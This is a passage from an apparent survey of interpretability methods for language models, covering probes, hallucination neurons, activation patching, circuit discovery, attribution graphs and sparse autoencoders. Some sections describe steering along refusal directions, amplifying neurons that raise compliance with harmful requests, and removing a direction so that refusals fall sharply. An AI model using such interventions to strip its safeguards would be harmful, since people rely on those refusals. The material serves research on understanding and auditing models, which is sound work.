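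Bob also needs the probe. In the version that is easier to implement, called online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block goes without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block, and they retrain it after each one. With K possible labels, n examples and a first block of m labels, the total length is

$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{j=m+1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j}$$

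where $q_j$ is the probability that the probe in use at that point gives to the correct label of example j.

For example, encoding 100 yes-or-no labels without a probe takes one bit each, or 100 bits. Suppose that after ten examples, a probe for one property gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, so each remaining label takes 0.15 bits. The total is 10 + 90 × 0.15, or about 24 bits. If a probe for a second property stays at chance until it has been trained on 50 examples and then reaches 0.9, the total is about 58 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second property is much harder to extract.

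Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment, measuring code length as well as accuracy. On ELMo's embedding layer, which represents each word without its context, a large probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 percent) than on the real parts of speech (93.7 percent). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, while the real ones took 173. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random task in eight, but the code was shorter for the real task in all ten.

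They also replaced ELMo's trained layers with random matrices, keeping only its word embeddings. In a second part-of-speech experiment, a probe on the first random layer still reached 95.7 percent accuracy, compared with 97.8 percent for the trained layer. The code lengths differed more, at 294 kilobits for the random layer and 192 for the trained one. Without this comparison, accuracy that high could be mistaken for evidence that training had taught the network grammar.

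Researchers still disagree about which probe to use. Barez and colleagues recommend the simplest one that works, because a complex probe may compute the property itself. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue against fixing the probe's design in advance, since a linear probe can be too simple for one task and can overfit on another. They choose the best probe for each representation and score the pair by its Bayesian evidence. This is the probability that such a probe would give the observed labels, averaged over all the weights it might have had before training. The score penalises probes that are too simple to fit the labels and probes flexible enough to fit almost any labels. In 28 tasks, random representations never beat pretrained ones by this measure. For someone examining a base model, how easily a probe can extract a property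 is often more informative than the probe's accuracy, and it may also bear on what the model learns in later fine-tuning.

### Removing a property

None of these checks shows that the model uses what the probe finds. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may ignore it. One test is to remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If w is the probe's direction, the simplest removal subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

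$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In the two-dimensional example, this turns (1.5, 3) into (0, 3). It also moves the averages for true and false statements to the same point, (0, 1), so the original probe can no longer tell the two classes apart. In a real model, a new probe can often find the property along another direction. Researchers therefore train a probe, remove its direction, train another, and repeat until new linear probes fail.

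*Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied this method to BERT, a pretrained model that predicts missing words. The experiments removed properties such as part of speech and measured the effect on BERT's predictions. A probe's accuracy in detecting a property was a poor guide to how much BERT relied on it.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found a sharper contrast in transformers that process sequences of balanced brackets, where researchers can calculate every relevant variable exactly. Probes could read the nesting depth (the number of brackets still open), even on sequences unlike the training data, but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect on the transformers' behaviour.

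A null result like this may mean that the model does not use the information, or that it holds a second copy that the removal missed. Positive results are also ambiguous, because removing one property can damage others that share its directions. Barez and colleagues describe a complementary test that copies information instead of deleting it. A researcher takes the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction from a run on a text with the property and puts it into a run on a text without the property. If the output changes accordingly, the model uses that part of the activation.

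### Steering as a test of cause

In symbols, a steered activation is

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Here α sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses its direction. With α = −1 and v = (1, 0), the activation (1.5, 3) becomes (0.5, 3), which is below the threshold of 1, so the probe now classifies the statement as false. If the model also begins to treat the statement as false, and a random direction of the same length has no such effect, there is good evidence that v influences the model's behaviour. The random comparison is needed because a large enough push in almost any direction can disrupt a model's output.

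The direction can come from a probe's weights or from a difference of means. To study refusal, for instance, researchers subtract the average activation on prompts a model answers from the average on prompts it refuses. Persona vectors, which represent character traits such as malice, are also differences of means.

Some directions work well as probes but poorly for steering. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that link a concept to its broader category and tested whether they could control the models' word predictions. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the directions scored fairly high on both reading the category and controlling predictions. In Qwen3 14B, the category was often readable, but the same directions only weakly influenced predictions.

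A probe's weights don't show which parts of the probe affect the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe for true and false statements and broke its direction into features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned components. Intervening on the features most closely aligned with the probe seldom changed the model's behaviour. When features were also chosen for how they activated, interventions flipped the behaviour 17.6 percent of the time, nearly three times as often.

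Successful steering shows that a vector can influence a behaviour, but it does not explain how the behaviour arises. Barez and colleagues caution that one vector may change several features at once or produce the behaviour by a route that the model doesn't normally use. A direction found on one set of prompts may also fail on another.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

Researchers can also probe individual neurons to try to pinpoint a fault. In *H-Neurons* (December 2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues reported that a tiny set of neurons predicts when a model will hallucinate, that is, give a fluent but false answer. They found the neurons in six instruction-tuned models and then looked for the same signal in the base models.

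They sampled ten answers from the model to each question in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without ever responding "I don't know" or similar. This filter removed lucky guesses and occasional slips. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that gave the model's answer.

For every neuron, they measured its share of the output of its feed-forward block. If neuron j has activation $z_{j,t}$ at token t, $d_j$ is the column of the output matrix that it multiplies, and $o_t$ is the block's total output, the contribution is

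$$c_{j,t} = \frac{|z_{j,t}|\,\lVert d_j \rVert}{\lVert o_t \rVert}$$

A neuron with an activation of 2 and a column of length 0.05, in a block whose output has length 10, contributes 0.01. Gao and colleagues averaged these values over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens. They trained a classifier to label only the answer tokens of false responses as positive. They used true answers and the surrounding words as negative examples so that the classifier would not select neurons that respond to factual claims in general or to ordinary grammar.

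The classifier was a linear probe with one weight $\theta_j$ per neuron and a penalty on the total size of the weights:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a false answer and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the probe's prediction. The last term, an L1 penalty, drives most weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. These made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model.

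They tested the probes on new questions from TriviaQA, web search questions (NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine. For comparison, they trained probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives accuracy in percent, with H-Neurons first and random neurons second; guessing would score 50.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
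|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

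H-Neurons did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on invented things, where the probe did worse than guessing. Random neurons also usually did better than guessing, reaching 80.9 percent on invented things in Mistral 7B, so some of the signal is spread widely through the network.

To test whether the H-Neurons causally affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 while the models ran. They measured four kinds of what they call over-compliance, rather than hallucination itself: accepting a false premise, such as that cats have feathers; following misleading information in the prompt; giving up a correct answer when the user objects; and carrying out harmful requests. Compliance generally rose with the factor, and rose faster in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. The rise was not always smooth,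 however, and in Gemma 3 4B, for example, giving in to objections first increased and then declined. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to satisfy the user, of which hallucination is one result. The experiment did not include a comparison with random neurons, so some of the change may come simply from disturbing the network.

The last experiment is the most relevant to diagnosis before fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues applied the probes, without retraining, to the base version of each model. They added "Answer:" to each question and stopped the model at the end of the line, so it would give a short answer instead of continuing the document. Fine-tuning changes the size of activations, so they reported AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC was well above 0.5 for all six models on all three sets of real questions, and above 0.86 for the two Mistral models on TriviaQA.

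They also compared each neuron's weights before and after fine-tuning and ranked the neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1). H-Neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral Small, so fine-tuning had hardly altered them. In the Gemma and Llama models the averages were above 0.58, a statistically significant but possibly small difference from the 0.5 expected of an average neuron. The AUROC results are stronger evidence that the signal exists before fine-tuning. But the probes came from the instruction-tuned models, so the experiment does not show that someone with only the base model would have found the same neurons.

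### The re-examination of H-Neurons

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search in two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant MedGemma 4B. They labelled whole responses and judged them by a fixed rule, but otherwise followed the original method closely. Detection worked again. In Gemma, probes trained and tested on the same kind of question reached an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. A probe trained on TriviaQA also reached 0.87 on BioASQ.

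Cavus and colleagues then examined whether these neurons were special. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected. An L1 penalty handles such cases poorly because, if two neurons carry the same signal, giving one a weight of 1 and the other 0 incurs the same penalty as giving each 0.5. Small accidents in the data then determine which one the probe selects. A penalty on squared weights is lower when the neurons share the weight, since 0.5² + 0.5² is only half of 1². When the researchers switched to such a penalty, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the top-ranked ones.

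The selection was also unstable when the search was repeated on five resamples of the training data. The overlap between two searches, measured as the number of neurons they had in common divided by the number that appeared in either, averaged between 0.45 and 0.69 depending on the questions, where 1 would mean identical sets. No neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question.

The evidence that the neurons cause false answers is weaker still. Switching them off lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA by 2.4 points (from 49.6 to 47.2 percent) and MedGemma's on BioASQ by 0.9 points (from 48.6 to 47.7 percent). Cavus and colleagues regard this as confirmation of a causal effect because both changes were statistically significant, but they tested the altered model against the unaltered one, not against the random control. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered Gemma's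 accuracy by 1.4 points, to 48.2 percent, and raised MedGemma's by 1.8 points, to 50.4 percent. The drop in accuracy from switching off the identified neurons is also surprising, since removing a cause of hallucination might be expected to raise accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen because the models declined to answer more often, if the judge counted refusals as wrong here as it did when labelling the training data.

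Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found that switching off the selected neurons in three instruction-tuned models had no significant effect, changing the rate of wrong answers by about 0.2 points. They also tested detection in five such models across six fields. The average AUROC was 0.78 within a field but only 0.56 when a probe was applied to another. This seems to conflict with the successful transfer to biomedical questions, but the tasks were very different. Gao and colleagues used short factual questions throughout, while Vaddi and Vaddi included moral judgements, the sentiment of financial news and the detection of vulnerable code. A wrong answer on those tasks is more a misclassification than an invented fact. Vaddi and Vaddi also left out the division by the block's total output when they measured each neuron's contribution.

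The evidence still supports a signal that predicts false answers to factual questions, but many sets of neurons can carry it, and which set the probe selects is partly accidental. A developer could use such a probe to flag doubtful answers, but deleting the neurons it selects is unlikely to eliminate hallucination. Both follow-up studies used only instruction-tuned models, so only Gao and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that the signal is already present after pretraining.

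## How does circuit analysis find the cause of a behaviour?

Circuit analysis is the search for the parts of a model that produce a behaviour and the connections between them. A probe may detect that a model is about to give a false answer, but to correct the fault, a developer also needs to know which computation leads to it. Researchers look for that computation by changing the model's activations and measuring the effect on the output. The method had its first detailed successes on small base models. The best-known account of a fault in a large model concerns invented answers in a post-trained assistant, and researchers could check only parts of it before fine-tuning.

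### Activation patching

The basic experiment is activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the model reads a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's output with the value saved from the clean run. If this makes the model more likely to answer "Paris", that component carries information relevant to the answer.

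The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), which is the model's score for the clean answer minus its score for the corrupted one, before the softmax. The share of the difference that the patch restores is

$$\text{restored share} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the clean prompt gives a difference of 3, in favour of "Paris", and the corrupted prompt gives −1, in favour of "Rome". Patching one attention head raises the corrupted prompt's difference to 2. The restored share is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 75 percent. This is not the head's portion of a fixed total, because the shares of different components need not add up to 100 percent. One component may pass its information through another, or two may do the same job.

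The answer also depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the key words for similar ones with adding random noise to their embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, a base model, noise made the feed-forward blocks around layer 16 look especially important for recalling facts. With swapped words, the peak was two to five times lower. In the smaller GPT-2, noise made one head in the first layer seem to harm a task it helps with. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive, so they recommend swapping words. They also prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer, because the probability can miss components that work against that answer.

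### A circuit in a base model

The standard example of a circuit comes from GPT-2 small, a base model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences that name two people, a task they called indirect object identification. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the prompt ends with "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

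They started at the output and worked backwards using path patching, which changes a head's effect along one chosen route and leaves its other effects alone. They took the replacement activations from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. They first found the heads that directly affect the choice of name, then the heads that affect those, and so on.

Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has already occurred. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) at the last word of the prompt read that signal and change the queries of the name-mover heads so that the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the prediction. To confirm that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues simulated each one attending fully to a single name. That name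 was among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. One class, the negative name movers, lowers the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the model's loss when it is wrong.

GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3 percent of 100,000 test sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent accuracy for the same model and task, perhaps because an answer counted as correct only if the model ranked the name above every other word. A developer would want to diagnose those failures, and a circuit based on average behaviour may not explain them.

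### Faster searches

Patching every component separately is slow. Testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 500 prompts takes 72,000 patched runs, and there are far more connections than heads. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a program that automates this work. It starts at the output and replaces the activation on each incoming connection with its corrupted value. If the score changes by less than a chosen threshold, the program deletes the connection. It then tests the connections that feed the remaining components. ACDC recovered most of the circuits researchers had previously found by hand, but Barez and colleagues note that its results depend on the threshold and on the order in which it tests connections.

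Attribution patching replaces these separate runs with an estimate. If e is the activation on a connection and L is the score, the predicted effect of changing e from its clean to its corrupted value is

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\right|_{e = e_{\text{clean}}}$$

The gradient on the right measures how quickly the score changes as e moves away from its clean value. If e is a single number that falls from 2 to 1 and the gradient is 1.5, the predicted change in the score is −1.5. Two ordinary runs provide the activations, and one backward pass provides the gradients for every connection.

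The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate up to the corrupted value, which is often wrong. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the estimates with true patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27 percent of the variance in the true effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Even so, the method matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, so finding the most important connections may not require measuring their effects precisely. Syed and colleagues point out, however, that the hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard.

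One recommendation is to use attribution patching to discard most connections and then run ACDC on the rest. Attribution patching doesn't work with a score that measures how far the output has moved from the clean run, because that score has a gradient of zero at the starting point, so every estimate would be zero.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a more accurate variant, EAP-IG, which combines gradients from several points between the two activations. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have since adapted EAP-IG to find circuits for individual prompts. This makes it more useful for diagnosing a single strange answer, when there may not be many similar examples to average over. Other methods train a mask that switches off connections while preserving the behaviour. They usually find smaller circuits, but the results can change with the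 random seed or learning rate.

### Criteria for judging a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model M, and F(C) the average when only circuit C is active. To silence the other components, they replace their activations with averages from the sentences with unrelated names. A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model:

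$$|F(M) - F(C)| \approx 0$$

It is complete if it includes every component that the model uses for the task. To test this, researchers remove the same group of components K from both the model and the circuit and compare the scores again:

$$|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

A circuit is minimal if it contains no irrelevant components. For each component, there should be some situation in which removing it noticeably changes the score, even if other components have to be removed first.

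Completeness matters because models have backup components. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 that do little while the name movers are working but copy the name when the name movers are switched off. Suppose the name movers normally give a score of 3, and the backups give 2 in their absence. A researcher who switches off the name movers sees the score fall by only 1 and may underestimate their importance. A proposed circuit without the backups still scores 3, so it passes the faithfulness test. But when the researcher removes the name movers from both the circuit and the whole model, the circuit scores 0 and the model scores 2, which shows that the circuit is missing something.

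Wang and colleagues' circuit did better than a simpler faithful circuit but failed the hardest tests. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is seldom small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour. They recommend comparing each circuit with random sets of components of the same size and repeating the search with paraphrased prompts and different random seeds. Negative results are also harder to interpret because backup components can take over from those that are switched off. This may be why Vaddi and Vaddi saw almost no change when they switched off hallucination neurons.

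### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Attention heads and feed-forward blocks often take part in many unrelated computations, so a circuit made of them can be hard to interpret. More recent methods build circuits from features instead. They use a transcoder, a network that learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input using a few active features at a time. A sparse autoencoder is similar, but it reconstructs an activation rather than imitating a computation.

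Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the block outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted block output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both prediction errors and feature activity, so only a small fraction of features are active on any token. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

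Ameisen and colleagues tested the method on an 18-layer research model that had only been pretrained. When they replaced its feed-forward blocks with a transcoder of 10 million features, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. To exclude easy cases, they tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence.

To study a particular prompt, researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to predict, and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The resulting replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, although it may compute that output differently.

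An attribution graph is a map of this replacement model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely outputs. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. A feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 therefore adds 2 to the target's input. A pruning program then removes about nine tenths of the nodes, at a cost of about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. Finally, researchers group related features by hand.

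Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic assistant. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This intervention is stronger evidence than the graph because it tests the original model rather than its replacement.

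### Why an assistant invents an answer

Lindsey and colleagues also used attribution graphs to study hallucination in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had already been post-trained to decline questions it could not answer. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and wrote that it could not find a definitive record of such a person. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

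In the graph for Batkin, features that respond to the format of a conversation with an assistant directly activated a group of "can't answer" features, so refusal seems to be the default. A group of "unknown name" features, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, strengthened the refusal. In the graph for Jordan, features specific to him activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the refusal.

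The researchers tested this explanation by intervening on the model. When they activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes answered with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper which other people wrote. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Recognising the name had apparently switched off the refusal even though the model could not name one of his papers.

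Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

They also ran the model without the conversation format, and it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". This imitates a base model, but the weights were still those of the finished assistant. Someone with only the base version could check some parts of the explanation and not others:

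| Part of the explanation | Could it be checked in a base model? |
|---|---|
| Features distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones | Yes |
| These features affect the recall of facts | Yes, by changing them and measuring the answers |
| The conversation format activates "can't answer" features | Only if the model has already learned from assistant dialogues |
| Familiarity suppresses refusal | Only if the model already declines questions |

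In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues found evidence for the first part. They used sparse autoencoders trained on a base model to find directions for known and unknown entities. Steering the chat version along these directions could make it refuse questions about known people or invent facts about unknown ones. Steering along the "unknown" direction also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning for chat repurposed a mechanism the base model already had.

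If so, a developer might search a base model for names that it recognises but can give few facts about. Later refusal training would be most likely to fail on these names, as it did with Karpathy. Neither study tested this prediction.

### How reliable are attribution graphs?

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by switching off features in the original model and comparing the effects on other features with the influences shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graphs ranked the effects perfectly. They also made the same changes to the replacement model and the original. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for nearby steps than for a long chain of steps.

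Feature labels can also mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results, describes two features that both seemed to represent green and were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other left the answer unchanged. The second feature was connected to colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question asked for the code for green. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar features and asked it to rank which would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 from example texts alone and 0.355 with information about the output words and later features that each feature promotes, which is still far from reliable.

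Error nodes limit how much a graph can explain. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, features and tokens accounted for 80 percent of the input to the important nodes, but only 61 percent of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt. The rest came from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37 percent traced back to the prompt. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled request for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace why the model refused.

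Researchers from five organisations later replicated the method on small open models, including GPT-2, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced their joint report. The replications reproduced many of the original findings but showed that making a replacement model imitate the original model more closely does not guarantee a better graph. Extra training brought the output of one GPT-2 replacement model closer to the original's, but the share of influence that traced back to the prompt fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

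Fixing the attention patterns leaves a larger gap. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" using an induction circuit, which Barez and colleagues describe in a two-layer transformer. One head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Sally" records that "Aunt" came before it. A later induction head uses this record to attend to "Sally" when "Aunt" appears again. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for this text showed only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, not why the model attended to it. Older methods based on attention heads can explain that step. In July 2025 the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's research site, published an extension that adds attention to the graphs and explains it through interactions between features.

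The choice of prompts can also determine what researchers find. By default, a graph leaves out inactive features, so a graph of the Karpathy answer alone would not show a suppressed refusal. The researchers found the suppression by comparing prompts with known and unknown names. Similarly, a graph of one calculation, such as 57 + 39, may not show the model's general method for addition. Other research suggests that models add numbers using a spiral-shaped representation, but attribution graphs split this into many separate features that work like entries in a lookup table.

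Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. They caution that a safety audit using the method could easily miss the computation that matters, so finding no problem is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Computing cost and labour

Training the transcoder takes most of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, using 2 million features and 1 billion tokens, and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, using 5 million features and 3 billion tokens. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that, once the transcoder is trained, making a graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model it tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter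 model. The study reduced the computation by tracing only the 7,500 most influential features. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making such graphs with open-weight models.

Reading the graphs takes longer than computing them. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and, when the method works, usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours. Checking the result with interventions can take longer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates some of the grouping and labelling that people otherwise do by hand.

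AI agents could do more of the circuit analysis, but researchers need a fair way to test them. Asking an agent to rediscover a famous circuit is a poor test because the answer may be in its training data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the name movers and S-inhibition heads of a GPT-2 small circuit when simply asked about it. It also wrongly credited the discovery to Anthropic, although Wang and most of the team worked at Redwood Research.

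## How can researchers find features they were not looking for?

A probe can find a property only if someone has named it and labelled examples of it. This works for a known fault such as sycophancy, but a developer examining a new base model may not know which faults to look for. Other tools start from the activations instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks each activation into a few parts, which people then try to label. The logit lens, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders turn activations into words. SAEs and the logit lens work on base models, but researchers have tested activation oracles and natural language autoencoders almost entirely on post-trained models. Any of these tools can produce a wrong explanation, so researchers have to confirm their findings by other means.

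### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than its activations have entries. It could do this by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few features at a time. An SAE tries to recover those directions from a large collection of activations, without any labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard design as an encoder followed by a decoder:

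$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here x is the activation, z lists how active each feature is, and f sets low values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

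The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the sum of the feature activities, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions replace this penalty with a fixed rule, such as TopK, which keeps only the k most active features. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has entries. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 features.

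Suppose, as a made-up example, that the activation is (3, 4) and the feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and gets 3, 4 and 5. A threshold of 4.5 removes the first two values. The decoder multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by 5, which gives back (3, 4). The first two directions could also produce (3, 4), but their total activity would be 7 instead of 5, so the penalty favours the single feature.

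This training does not reveal what a feature means. As with transcoders, a person labels the features afterwards, or a language model does, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes. If the third direction in the example were most active on court judgments, someone might label it "legal language". Researchers can test a label by asking another language model to use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

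### Features for known and unknown names

The entity features from the discussion of invented answers are a good test of what SAEs can offer before fine-tuning. Ferrando and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs trained on the base versions of Gemma 2. They asked the 2B and 9B models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest.

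For every SAE feature, they then measured how often it was active on the last token of a known name and how often on the last token of an unknown one. The score for a "known" feature is the difference:

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

"Do I Know This Entity?" looked for features that distinguish names a model knows from names it doesn't. It scored "known" features by subtracting the fraction of unknown names on which a feature was active from the fraction of known names on which it was active. A feature active on 90 percent of known names and 5 percent of unknown ones would score 0.85. For "unknown" features, it reversed the subtraction. To find features that worked for all four types of entity, it chose the one whose lowest score across the types was highest. It also excluded features that were active on more than 2 percent of random tokens. The best features were in the middle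 layers. In the 2B model, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the made-up names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

The team then tested these base-model features on the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions it could not answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. When they amplified the "unknown" feature, the 2B chat model declined almost every question. Amplifying the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

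The amplification was about twice as large as the residual stream, so Ferrando and colleagues also amplified ten random features at the same strength for comparison. They then removed the "unknown" direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, and refusals fell sharply. The removal is stronger evidence than the amplification that the chat model uses the direction, because it does not force an unusually large value into the network.

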